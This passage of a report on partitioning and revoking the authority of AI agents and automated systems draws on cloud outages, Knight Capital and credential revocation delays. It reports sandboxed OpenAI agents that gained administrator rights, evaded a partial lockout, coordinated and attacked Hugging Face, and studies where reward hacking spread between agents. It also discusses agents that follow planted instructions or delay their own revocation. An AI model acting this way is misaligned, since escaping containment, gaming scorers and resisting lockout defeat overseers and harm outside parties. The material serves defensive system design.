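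The outage also affected other regions. Some customers of Redshift, AWS's data analysis service, could not run queries in any region because Redshift relied on the identity system in Northern Virginia to look up user groups.

Automatic health checks caused further trouble by removing healthy servers whose network settings had not arrived yet. AWS is adding a limit on how much capacity one load balancer, which spreads requests among servers, can remove this way. Boeing's original MCAS software lacked a similar limit on its total effect. AWS also turned off the Enactors worldwide until it could fix them.

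### Keeping repair tools outside the failed system

Cloudflare found a similar weakness in its emergency access after two global outages in late 2025. The company used its own security products to control access to its systems, so an outage of its network could lock out the engineers who had to repair it. Only a few people had emergency access, and they could use only some of the tools. Cloudflare built backup ways to authorise staff for 18 important services, then tested them in April 2026 in a drill with more than 200 people.

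Companies that use AWS have to prepare as well. AWS's *Appendix A* recommends creating an emergency administrator in advance, with all the necessary permissions, and locking the credentials in a physical or virtual vault. A company that waits until an emergency to create this administrator or attach the permissions needs the IAM control plane, which may be down.

This advice conflicts with CISA's suggestion that emergency accounts expire quickly. A physical vault largely resolves the conflict because an agent can't open it by sending commands, but a virtual vault is safe only if it lies outside the agent's closure.

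Companies may also need to redirect traffic from a failed region. AWS's *Data and control planes for routing control* describes switches that do this and run across five regions. The control plane for creating the switches runs in only one region, and AWS warns that it is not highly available. A company therefore has to create the switches and record how to reach them before an outage.

### Losing a whole account

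A cloud provider has authority over a company's whole account, no matter how the company divides authority within it. Two failures at Google Cloud show what can happen when the provider makes a mistake.

UniSuper, an Australian pension fund with more than 647,000 members, lost a private cloud hosted by Google in May 2024. According to Google Cloud's *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024), Google staff left one field blank in an internal tool when they set up the private cloud in 2023, so the system gave it a one-year term and automatically deleted it when the term ended. UniSuper received no warning because Google sent warnings only for deletions that customers had requested.

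UniSuper had a duplicate of its systems, but the deletion removed that too. According to the companies' joint statement (UniSuper, 2024), the deletion reached two geographies. According to Google's later account, it affected one private cloud across two zones in a single region. In either case, the original and the duplicate were in the same compartment for deletion.

Backups made recovery possible, though it took several days of work around the clock. The joint statement credits backups with another provider. Google credits backups in its own storage service, which the deletion did not affect, along with backup software from another company. Both accounts can be true, but if Google had closed UniSuper's entire account, the backups held elsewhere might have been the only ones UniSuper could reach.

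Railway, the hosting provider in the PocketOS case, lost access to its Google account on 19 May 2026. In Railway's *Incident Report*, Khanduri and De Arkland (2026) write that Google mistakenly suspended the account in an automated action that affected many customers. Google had not publicly explained the suspension when InfoQ (2026) covered it later that month.

Railway also ran customers' programs on its own machines and at AWS, and those programs kept running. However, the software that directed visitors to them got its routes from a control plane in Google's cloud. It used stored copies of the routes until they expired, and then visitors could not reach any program on Railway in any region. Railway had designed the control plane to survive the loss of several machines and ran it in more than one zone, but all of it depended on one Google account.

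Google restored access to the account within about 20 minutes of Railway's first alert, but this did not restart the service. Disks, servers and networking each had to recover separately, and the outage lasted about eight hours. Railway then sent GitHub so many requests at once that GitHub limited them, which blocked some logins and software builds.

UniSuper lost its running systems but could restore them from backups, whereas many of Railway's systems were still running when it lost the ability to direct visitors to them. Static stability prevents an outage only if the old settings remain usable for longer than the repair takes. Railway's stored routes lasted an hour at most, much less than the recovery took, and Google's network in 2019 ran on its old settings for only a few minutes.

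Railway now plans to spread its control-plane database across AWS and its own machines, so it can survive the loss of any one cloud. It also plans to use Google only as a backup for serving customers' programs.

### What changes when an AI agent is the operator

Many of these protections work just as well if an AI agent runs the service. If the agent has a bad aim or follows planted instructions, a rule that rejects dangerous requests regardless of origin still applies, and backups under a separate administrator still survive. Repair tools outside the failed system also remain useful, but only if they are outside the agent's closure too. Facebook's engineers accepted slower recovery from an accident in return for better everyday security. That trade-off looks even better with an agent in charge, because the locks that slow down engineers also keep the agent away from their repair tools.

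Other protections depend on faults being accidental. Cloudflare now applies configuration changes to a small share of its traffic first, then stops and reverses them if automatic checks detect a problem. This should catch many of an agent's mistakes. But an agent trying to cause harm could write a change that causes no problems until it has reached every server. Gradual release would still slow the agent down if the agent couldn't control the schedule or the checks.

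Static stability can also preserve a harmful setting. If an agent makes a bad change and the control plane then fails, the service will keep running on that change, because the system has no record that the previous settings were better. An agent that can disable the identity system's control plane might also delay having its own permissions revoked.

Some systems are designed to fail open, meaning they keep serving users when a check stops working. Cloudflare does this for its bot detection if neither the new settings nor the old ones are usable. This is sensible after an accident, but an agent that can corrupt both sets of settings could turn off the detection deliberately. A check that restricts the agent itself should therefore fail closed, blocking the agent's requests if the check stops working.

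The calculation for cells also changes. If a software fault stays in one of 100 cells, it affects 1 percent of customers. But an agent with permission to delete all 100 can send 100 requests, so the share it can affect is

(number of cells in its closure) / (total number of cells).

To bring this back down to 1 percent, the company has to give the agent authority over only one cell and keep the shared control plane out of the agent's closure. It could put a different agent in charge of each cell, but the 1 percent limit would then hold only if the agents did not share a fault or act together.

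## Does it help to divide authority among several AI agents?

A company can give each compartment its own AI agent. At the pumping station, one agent might control the pumps and the outlet valve while another sets the alarm limits. If the pump agent makes a mistake or follows a planted instruction, it can't also silence the alarm. If the company stops trusting one agent, it can lock that agent out completely and keep the other running.

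Dividing authority protects the station only if the agents don't fail together or combine their permissions, which they can do without planning to. Suppose the company scores the alarm agent on how few false alarms it raises and the pump agent on its electricity bill. The alarm agent may raise the alarm limits, while the pump agent fills the tower completely whenever electricity is cheap. The tower could then overflow and flood the street without warning.

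### How much a shared cause matters

Suppose each of two agents misbehaves with probability 0.01 in a given month. If their failures are independent, both misbehave with probability 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. Reliability engineers rarely assume this, even for duplicate valves. They estimate a beta factor, β, which is the fraction of a component's failures that come from a cause it shares with the other components. If β is 0.1, then

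shared cause: 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001

separate causes: (0.01 − 0.001)² ≈ 0.0001

both misbehave: about 0.0011.

This is 11 times the figure for independent agents, even though nine tenths of each agent's failures are unrelated to the other agent. Adding a third agent with the same exposure hardly helps. The probability that all three misbehave is about 0.001, compared with one in a million if they were independent. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) applies the same model to AI reviewers and shows that adding reviewers cannot reduce the chance of a missed fault below the probability of the shared cause.

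The calculation can also understate the harm from a shared cause. Unrelated errors by two agents in the same month will rarely combine to cause a flood. But if both agents read the same maintenance report, an attacker can plant instructions in it for one to raise the limits and the other to keep pumping.

### Copies, different models and ordinary software

The value of β depends on what holds the second permission. Ghanem and Al-Bander use four values in a numerical study of audits. The table applies them to two controllers that each misbehave with probability 0.01.

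| Holder of the second permission | β | Probability that both misbehave |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of the same model with the same tools | 0.90 | 0.0090 |
| Another version of the model with shared tools | 0.70 | 0.0070 |
| A model from a different developer | 0.46 | 0.0046 |
| Different models, with ordinary software for the critical checks | 0.05 | 0.0006 |

Only the 0.46 rests on a measurement of AI models. In an earlier study, nine AI judges from seven model families carried only about as much information as two independent ones. If ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two judges, n judges are worth

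n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones, so nine judges are worth two when ρ is about 0.44. At that correlation, even an unlimited number would be worth only 2.3. Ghanem and Al-Bander convert this correlation into a β of 0.46, which is the highest value consistent with it, and warn that the judges were scoring text, not auditing agents. For comparison, they cite a range of 0.005 to 0.05 from IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, for equipment of deliberately different designs.

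A copy of the same model is the weakest choice of checker, because whatever misled the original will probably mislead the copy. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) gives a formula in which a checker that normally catches a fraction q of errors catches only q(1 − ρ) if it shares the cause of the error with probability ρ. A checker that normally catches 90 percent of errors would catch 45 percent if it shared the cause half the time.

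Models from different developers are less likely to make the same errors, but the difference is smaller than their separate origins suggest. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors correlate more strongly between models from the same developer and between models that are individually more accurate. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 15 models and found an average error correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.46 between families on a mixture of subjects. On a harder test, the figures were 0.40 and 0.38.

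A company that measures only the correlations between pairs of agents' failures may also underestimate the risk that all the agents fail at once. Chen gave 67 models from 21 providers the same 330 mathematics problems, and all 67 failed on 17 of them, or 5.2 percent. A standard statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted about 2 percent.

Similar results appear in less exact subjects. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 percent, while the best single model scored 90.5 percent.

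The Colombian result seems to support separation of duty more than voting. On 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right. If a dangerous action needs every agent's consent, one sound agent can stop it even when the majority is wrong. But one faulty agent can also block legitimate work.

The mechanism that combines the agents' decisions can fail too. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, had three models read the official hazard statements for nine chemicals, ten times each. The best model made no errors in 90 runs and the worst made 30, while a majority vote made one. They calculate that a voting program that failed 5 percent of the time would cancel most of the vote's advantage over the second-best model. Failures in a program that checks whether both agents have approved an action could likewise cancel much of the benefit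 of requiring two approvals.

Ordinary software is often better suited to hold the second permission. A short program that refuses any alarm limit above a fixed maximum can't obey instructions in a maintenance report, and it shares no training data with the pump agent. However, Ghanem and Al-Bander note that it may still read its data through the same faulty connection as the agent, or contain the same misunderstanding of what the plant requires. They cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 programs, written separately to one specification, failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A program also checks only what its programmers thought to check, so it is better at enforcing a fixed limit than at judging whether a repair plan is sensible.

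Most of these studies measure wrong answers, but an agent may exceed its authority even when it has the right answer. An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 gives more direct evidence of how separate agents misbehave together.

### Sandboxes that shared a package server

OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills with a set of tasks called ExploitGym. Each agent worked in its own sandbox, an isolated computing environment without direct internet access. The sandboxes could all reach one internal server that supplied the software packages agents needed for their work, and many of them used the same credential for it. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents in training runs were already leaving one another notes on the server in May. The shared credential let them do this without exploiting a software flaw.

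On 26 June, agents gained administrator rights on the server. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, but the staff on call advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. The agents' activity then overloaded the server, which went down late on 4 July.

OpenAI responded on 5 and 6 July by partly locking the agents out. It took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and brought up a rebuilt server. New sandboxes no longer received the shared credential, and OpenAI blocked the routes it knew the agents had used and restricted the requests they could make. The cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July, but the sandboxes could still reach the package server, which could still fetch material from outside.

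On 8 July, agents used another previously unknown flaw to reach the internet through the rebuilt server. They also set up a new message board on the server that day. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that the agents could post there with only the minimal permissions needed to install packages. The server's designers had not built it to keep users' activity separate.

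Separating the sandboxes added little protection, as measured by k, the number of unknown flaws an intruder needs. An intruder could reach the internet through one flaw in the shared server (k = 1) and could communicate with other agents without using any (k = 0).

About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and broke into parts of its live systems between 11 and 13 July. The agents shared credentials and techniques on a message board, so an agent could use access that another had gained. In effect, each agent's closure included whatever the others had posted.

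The agents' misbehaviour also had a common cause. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, and some of those may be impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 22 percent of the set but 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board. METR found that agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to trick the automatic scorer, and that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI had given thousands of agents tasks they could not solve, so the agents' failures were far from independent.

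Most of the agents ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for roughly 5 percent of the activity (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). The attack therefore crossed from one model to another, though both came from OpenAI.

OpenAI discovered the attack late. Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a worried customer. An internal alert on 19 July led OpenAI to connect the break-in to its own agents on 20 July. The containment that followed went much further than the lockout two weeks earlier:

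| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 19 July | Began stopping the active ExploitGym runs |
| 20 July | Blocked ExploitGym entirely, deleted 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and cut the sandboxes off from the package server and the internet |
| 23 July | Reported that it had shut down all work with the research model's family and locked the weights |
| 25 July | Stopped all training and use of the research model and models derived from it |
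| 29 July | Shut down one more version of the model that it had missed |

Earlier agents had also left key material on the package server for their successors. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found it and used it to regain administrator rights. Shutting down the earlier agents would not have prevented this, because later agents could still access anything left in a shared place.

OpenAI is now changing the structure as well as the permissions. Untrusted model code has to run in virtual machines, with one layer of network isolation around the sandbox and an independent one around the wider cluster. Neither the agents nor a service they have taken over should be able to change these boundaries. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the shared services, since a locked-down sandbox is of little use if it connects to a less restricted server.

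It is harder to say how much the agents influenced one another. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, argues that a group of agents can be unsafe even if each is fairly safe alone, and quotes an agent that justified continuing the attack by pointing to its peers. But Anderson notes that agents probably had to be looking for ways to cheat before they could find the message board, so the board may have attracted agents that were already misbehaving. OpenAI had also turned off safeguards it uses in its products and has not published the prompt it gave the agents, as Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out. An experiment can test whether agents influence one another by randomly choosing which agents see another's misconduct.

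### Cheating that spreads from agent to agent

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 such experiments with 20,111 agents and six commercial models. Each agent received a programming problem with several tests, one of which expected a wrong answer, so a correct program would fail it. The instructions told agents not to tailor their code to the tests and to report a task they could not complete as specified. An agent counted as cheating if it made its program pass the faulty test.

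Agents in a team could open a shared record of their teammates' work, which usually labelled each submission as accepted or rejected. The table gives results for gpt-5.6-luna, the OpenAI model Vaid used most. The rows come from different experiments, so small differences between them mean little.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| No teammates' work | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
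| A teammate's cheat, labelled as accepted | 94% |
| The same label, followed by a note that an audit had reversed it | 68% |
| A teammate's cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

In the last row, a second agent reviewed the work and rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but the rejected code stayed in the record, and about a third of the agents that could see it cheated too. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected cheats from the record would stop this.

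Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to test how far cheating could spread from one agent. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents were always honest. When the honest agents stayed silent, the share of the other agents that cheated on the first problem rose from 11 percent to 30 percent over three further rounds. Across the networks, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. When the honest agents instead posted warnings about the faulty test, 12 percent were cheating by the last of these rounds.

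Warnings worked much better before the system had accepted a cheat. In teams whose record had no labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated after seeing one cheater's code. One warning reduced that number to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. But when the record labelled the cheat as accepted, 82 percent of agents cheated despite a warning. An honest agent may therefore need the authority to withdraw a teammate's work, as well as a way to complain about it.

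Cheating varied greatly between models. One accepted cheat in the record raised cheating from 9 to 86 percent for GPT-4.1 and from 17 to 58 percent for gpt-5.6-terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Giving the second permission to a different model may therefore protect against misconduct better than the studies of wrong answers suggest, provided the company has tested that model under the same pressure. The company can't rely on the developer's name, since Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than an OpenAI model did.

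Giving the next problem to a new agent also reduced cheating. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70 percent of agents cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, even though the new record was empty. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39 percent cheated, close to the 32 percent for agents that had never seen a cheat. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem.

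Vaid's tasks gave agents an unusually strong incentive to cheat, because no program could pass every test without cheating, and a teammate's cheat showed the others a method that worked, as well as setting a bad example. These agents controlled nothing outside a programming exercise, but cheating has also spread among agents doing research. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes agents that were proving mathematical statements. One found a way to get false proofs past the automatic checker, and the system put every accepted proof into a shared library. Other agents found the false proofs there while looking for good techniques. Like OpenAI's package server, the library connected agents that had separate permissions.

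### Counting the agents that an agent can influence

If agents can influence one another, a blast radius that covers only an agent's own permissions is too small. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, by Parisel, therefore also includes the permissions of other agents. It uses a graph with an arrow from one agent to another if the first can write to something that the second reads. If two agents can exchange messages directly, the arrows go both ways, because even an agent that only receives orders can influence the sender through its replies. An agent's "effective autonomy" is everything it can do, plus everything that can be done by any agent it can reach by following the arrows.

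Suppose the pump agent at the pumping station writes a maintenance log that the alarm agent reads. The pump agent holds p1 and p2, the permissions to set the pump speed and move the outlet valve. Through the log, its effective autonomy also includes p3, the permission to change the alarm limits. These three permissions form the minimal dangerous set for an unnoticed burst, so the partition has not split the set when permissions are counted by effective autonomy.

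Parisel's model also checks for approvals that agents could corrupt. In the worked example, one agent asks for some material to be released, and another decides whether to approve the request using evidence that the requester supplies. Each agent stays within the limit on its own reach, but the model flags the pair because the requester can influence the decision about its own request. A company that separates requests from approvals can easily create this weakness by letting the requester write the case file.

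The graph is a screening model in which an arrow means that one agent could influence another. Parisel does not claim that the first agent can command the second or that any data passes between them. Many agents in Vaid's experiments did not copy the cheats they saw, but an upper bound on damage should still count every arrow.

However, the model may leave out arrows that matter. To keep the graph manageable, it drops any link whose influence falls below a threshold that the company chooses. It measures influence by how far apart the agents' resources are in the company's structure:

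distance = m / 2^(2D + 1),

where D is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both resources, and m is a number from 1 to 2 that rises with their sensitivity. The influence of one agent on another is the largest distance between anything the first can write and anything the second can read. In Parisel's example, a link between finance and engineering has a value of 0.219, which is also the threshold.

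This works badly for the pumping station. If the pumps, the log and the alarm settings all belong to one department at depth 3, the distance between any two of them is at most 2/128, or about 0.016. The model would drop the arrow from the pump agent to the alarm agent, although their permissions are dangerous together because they concern the same tower. It also gives deleting something no more weight than reading it, and Parisel says that physical safety would need additional labels. A plant operator who uses the method should set the threshold to zero, so that every shared file and message channel counts, and check the combined permissions against the list of minimal dangerous sets.

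## What can go wrong while authority is being withdrawn?

An agent may still be able to use its permissions for minutes or hours after an operator revokes them. Meanwhile, the plant or service may lose work it needed from the agent.

### Why revocation takes time

A large cloud service checks permissions on many computers, and a change has to reach all of them. According to Google Cloud's *Access change propagation*, a policy change typically takes 2 minutes to spread but may take 7 minutes or longer. If the agent gets its permissions through a group, its removal from the group may take hours to spread. Removing a member generally takes longer to spread than adding one.

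Open sessions and tokens cause further delay because many services accept a token until it expires, without checking again whether its holder should still have access. The table gives delays from AWS's *Understanding authentication sessions in IAM Identity Center*, Google Cloud and Microsoft. A service account is an account for a program instead of a person.

| What the operator does | What may keep working | For how long |
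|---|---|---|
| Disables an AWS user | Open sessions in applications | About 30 minutes |
| Disables an AWS user | Open sessions in a cloud account | Up to 12 hours |
| Deletes a Google service account's key | Tokens that the key has already produced | Up to 60 minutes, or 12 hours if the owner allows longer tokens |
| Disables a Microsoft user | Access tokens | 1 hour by default |

An operator can shorten some of these delays. AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* describes a button that blocks every request from sessions that began before the operator pressed it or within about 30 seconds afterwards. It affects everyone who uses the role, so people may lose unsaved work. It doesn't affect long-term keys, and an agent that is still allowed to take on the role can start a new session after the 30 seconds.

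Microsoft offers a system that notifies services when an administrator disables an account. Microsoft aims for a nearly immediate response but says it may take up to 15 minutes. Because access can be revoked faster this way, the system allows tokens to last up to 28 hours. If a notice is lost, an agent could therefore keep its access for much longer than it would without the system.

Revocation can also take longer than an operator expects. Leon (2026), in *Google API keys keep working after you delete them*, deleted ten Google API keys and kept sending requests with them. The keys worked for another 8 to 23 minutes, with a median of about 16. A minute after deletion, 79 percent of requests succeeded in one trial and 5 percent in another, so an agent could keep trying until a request got through. Google first declined to fix this, then reopened the report in May 2026. Shorter delays are possible,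 since Google's service account keys stopped working after about 5 seconds.

Work that an agent has started can continue after the agent's session ends. AWS (2025) introduced background jobs that can run for up to 90 days, and according to AWS's *User background sessions*, they can continue after the user signs out. At the pumping station, the agent might have scheduled a pump to start at 3 a.m. If the scheduler starts pumps with its own rights, revoking the agent's permission does not cancel the job.

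The agent may also have created new credentials or passed existing ones to other programs. Google Cloud advises administrators to check for database accounts, login keys on individual machines, and deployed programs that have their own service accounts. Deleting the original account may leave all of these intact.

### Rate, time and budget

Suppose an agent manages a company's virtual machines and can damage at most r of them a minute. Somebody notices after d minutes, and the revocation takes another v minutes to have full effect. If the agent also has a total budget of B machines, then

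machines damaged ≤ the smaller of r × (d + v) and B.

If an AI controller can affect 5 machines a minute, and it takes 10 minutes to detect a problem and another 15 to revoke the controller's permissions, up to 5 × 25 = 125 machines are exposed. A budget of 20 machines would limit the damage to that number.

At 5 machines per minute, the agent would use up its budget of 20 machines in 4 minutes. Faster detection would therefore reduce the maximum damage only if it brought the whole response below 4 minutes. The budget is most valuable when revocation is slow. If the agent's session lasts another 12 hours, the agent could affect 5 × (10 + 720) = 3,650 machines without the budget, but only 20 with it.

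The rate r has to be the highest the agent can reach, not its normal rate. If the agent can open ten sessions that each change 5 machines a minute, r is 50. The budget must cover all the sessions together, and software outside the agent's closure has to enforce it. That software should also deduct a job from the budget when the agent schedules it, because the job may run after the revocation.

The number of machines affected is a poor measure of the damage if one of them holds the only copy of the customer records. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database needed just one request. A company can make changes to such a machine use up more of the agent's budget, or exclude the machine from the agent's authority. A budget can also delay honest work. If the limit is 20 machines, a repair that involves 30 will stop at 20 until somebody approves the rest.

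### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, had set a limit on one of its accounts, but no software enforced it. On 1 August 2012, an automated system sent millions of unwanted orders to the stock market and lost the company more than $460 million. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes what happened. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings.

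The system was a router that split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to trading venues. It had once used a function called Power Peg, which counted the shares traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the servers. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program, which left Power Peg with no working way to stop, and did not retest it.

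In late July 2012, Knight installed new code on the router's servers that reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order, that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and Knight did not require anyone to check the work. When flagged orders arrived on 1 August, seven servers handled them correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg and kept sending orders.

Knight's system sent staff 97 emails about a Power Peg error before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. After the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. But Knight's monitoring program could not block orders, did not display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy.

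In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and a short position (shares it had sold without owning) of about $3.15 billion. Together, these positions grew by an average of roughly $2.5 million a second. An automatic limit of $2 million on the total could have stopped the router almost immediately if it also counted orders still waiting to trade.

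Knight's staff tried to repair the router while it was running. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working properly. Flagged orders were still arriving, and those servers still had Power Peg, so they began to malfunction in the same way as the eighth.

Undoing a recent change is a sensible response to a new fault, but it helps only if the old version is safe under current conditions. Here, the flag had been given a new meaning, and orders still used it that way after the code was reverted. An operator who replaces a suspect agent with last month's version faces a similar risk if the agent's tools or messages have changed since then.

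The SEC found that Knight had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Disconnecting the router would have stopped the unwanted orders even before anyone understood their cause. Knight later paid $12 million to settle the charges. The SEC (2013) called the case the first enforcement action under its rule on market access controls.

### Harm by action and harm by omission

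Knight's rollback changed the router's program but did not remove its authority to trade. Revoking a permission, by contrast, can never enlarge a controller's closure.

Revoking an agent's authority can leave a plant without something it needs. This can cause harm by omission, such as a town running out of water because nobody is running the pumps. Harm by action occurs when the agent itself does the damage, for example by running the pumps too long and flooding a street.

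Google Cloud warns that disabling a service account immediately cuts off every program that uses it. If an agent shares an account with the billing system, stopping the agent also stops the billing. Giving each program its own account avoids this. Instead of disabling the account, the operator can also apply a deny policy that blocks only sensitive operations, which gives investigators time without stopping all the agent's work.

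The agent could always have caused harm by stopping work. Revoking its authority makes the interruption certain, but lets the operator choose when it happens and arrange a replacement first. A company that can't revoke its agent's permissions without cutting off the town's water would have the same problem if the agent crashed.

### Safe states and the last command

A safe state is a condition in which a plant can remain without active control. For a fired heater, this usually means the gas is off. Engineers can fit the gas valve with a spring that closes it if the control signal or power fails.

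Some plants have no permanent safe state. Stopping the pumps at the pumping station prevents an overflow, but the town then slowly empties the tower. The alternative is to hold the last command, leaving the pumps at the speed the controller last set.

Suppose the water is 30 centimetres below the rim and 240 centimetres above the lowest acceptable level. The pumps add 3 centimetres a minute. The town uses 2 centimetres a minute by day and 0.5 at night.

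| After the revocation | By day | At night |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the last pump speed | Overflows in 30 minutes | Overflows in 12 minutes |
| Stop the pumps | Reaches the lowest level in 2 hours | Reaches the lowest level in 8 hours |

Stopping the pumps gives the operator more time in both cases. If the pumps had been adding exactly what the town was using, holding their speed would have been better until demand changed.

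Holding the last command works well when a trusted controller loses its connection for a few seconds. It is a poor choice for a suspect agent, because the last command may be the harmful one. An agent that expects a lockout could deliberately issue a harmful last command. A simple backup controller that starts and stops the pumps according to the water level would avoid having to choose between the two rows of the table.

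### Handing the plant to a person

A sudden change of controller can itself cause damage. Suppose the agent is running a pump at 70 percent of full speed, while the dial on the manual control panel is set to 20 percent. Switching to manual would slow the pump abruptly, and the resulting pressure wave could damage a pipe.

Control engineers use bumpless transfer to prevent a sudden jump when an operator takes over from an automatic controller. The manual setting follows the automatic one until the switch, so a pump running at 70 percent speed stays there until the operator changes it. If that speed is dangerous, the operator should reduce it as quickly as the pipes can safely withstand.

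Handing over to a conventional automatic controller requires similar care. Many of these controllers add up past errors and use the total to correct the plant. If one runs in the background without controlling the pumps, its total can grow very large and make it overreact when it takes over. Engineers therefore set the total to match the pumps' current speed just before the transfer.

The new operator also has to know what state the plant is in. The agent's summary may omit a scheduled job or a changed alarm limit, so the operator needs sensors and logs that the agent can't alter.

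CISA and its partners warn that people can also lose the skill to run a plant by hand. In June 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots had not trained to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings. They stalled the aircraft, which hit the sea less than five minutes later, killing all 228 people on board.

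Operators are likely to take over from an AI agent under similarly bad conditions, because they usually revoke its permissions when something has gone wrong. Running the station by hand for one shift a month would reduce efficiency somewhat, but it would keep the staff in practice and show whether they can take over within the two hours that the tower allows by day.

### Which permissions to revoke first

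If physical harm is only minutes away, the operator should first remove the agent's control of the actuators. A switch beside the pump can transfer it to manual control immediately, while the agent's token may stay valid for another hour. At Knight, the equivalent would have been to cut the router's connection to the market. This order works only if the agent can't reverse the switch by command, and the operator must still revoke the agent's other permissions afterward.

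If there is no immediate danger but the agent can issue credentials, the operator should usually revoke that right first. Otherwise the agent can replace permissions as fast as the operator revokes them. Leon cites earlier research in which even a four-second delay at AWS was long enough for a deleted key to create new credentials. The operator then has to find the credentials the agent has already issued, and Google Cloud recommends searching the logs for keys and accounts that appeared during the incident.

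The list of minimal dangerous sets may help identify a better first step. At the pumping station, if the first step is to revoke the right to issue backup credentials (p5), the agent can still delete all the data until the next revocation takes effect. If the first step is instead to revoke the right to delete the live database (p7), the live data is protected, and the agent can't regain that right.

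Revoking all authority at once is right if the agent, or an attacker controlling it, may react to losing some of it, and if the plant has a safe state or a replacement ready. A break-in at Trivy, a widely used security scanner, shows the danger of revoking access step by step. Attackers stole a privileged token in late February 2026, and the Trivy team replaced its credentials on 1 March. According to OSV's *Trivy ecosystem supply chain briefly compromised* (2026), the team did not revoke all the old credentials at once, so the attackers could have used one that still worked to steal the new credentials.

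*Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), by Aqua Security, the company behind the Trivy scanner, adds that the replacement was incomplete and left the attackers with some access. The attackers published a malicious version of Trivy on 19 March. The team contained that attack within hours, but the attackers published more malicious versions on 22 March. OpenAI's partial lockout in early July 2026 likewise left its agents with a route to the internet.

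Google Cloud generally advises replacing a credential by creating a new one, distributing it and then revoking the old one, which avoids an outage. This is risky if the suspect agent can read the places where the new credential will go. In that case, the operator should block the agent first, accept the interruption and then distribute new credentials.

To revoke everything at once, the operator must already have a complete list of credentials and a quick way to disable them. The procedure in AWS's *Revoke active IAM role sessions created by permission sets* relies on a deny-all policy set up in advance, and AWS recommends automating most of the steps. Even then, the revocations will take effect at slightly different times.

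If the operator restores access too soon, a stolen token that has not expired could also start working again. Google Cloud recommends waiting at least 60 minutes after disabling a service account before turning it back on, and longer if its tokens last longer.

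## How is a partition designed in advance?

An operator who plans a lockout during an emergency will probably miss something. A company can do most of this planning before it gives an agent any authority, by starting from the harms it wants to prevent and working back to the permissions.

| Step | Reason |
|---|---|
| 1. Name the losses to prevent | A permission is dangerous only in relation to some harm |
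| 2. Find the commands that could cause them | Many accidents come from ordinary commands given at the wrong moment |
| 3. Map each permission to its effects | A permission's name rarely reveals everything it allows |
| 4. Compute the minimal dangerous sets | A short list covers every dangerous combination |
| 5. Assign permissions so that no compartment's closure contains one of these sets | No agent can then cause a listed harm by itself |
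| 6. Put recovery and revocation outside every AI compartment | An agent that controls them can undo a lockout or make damage permanent |
| 7. Prepare lockout levels | Nobody has to invent one under pressure |
| 8. Rehearse them | An untried lockout may leave a gap or stop the plant |
| 9. Recheck after each change | One new rule can make a safe compartment dangerous |

### From losses to harmful commands

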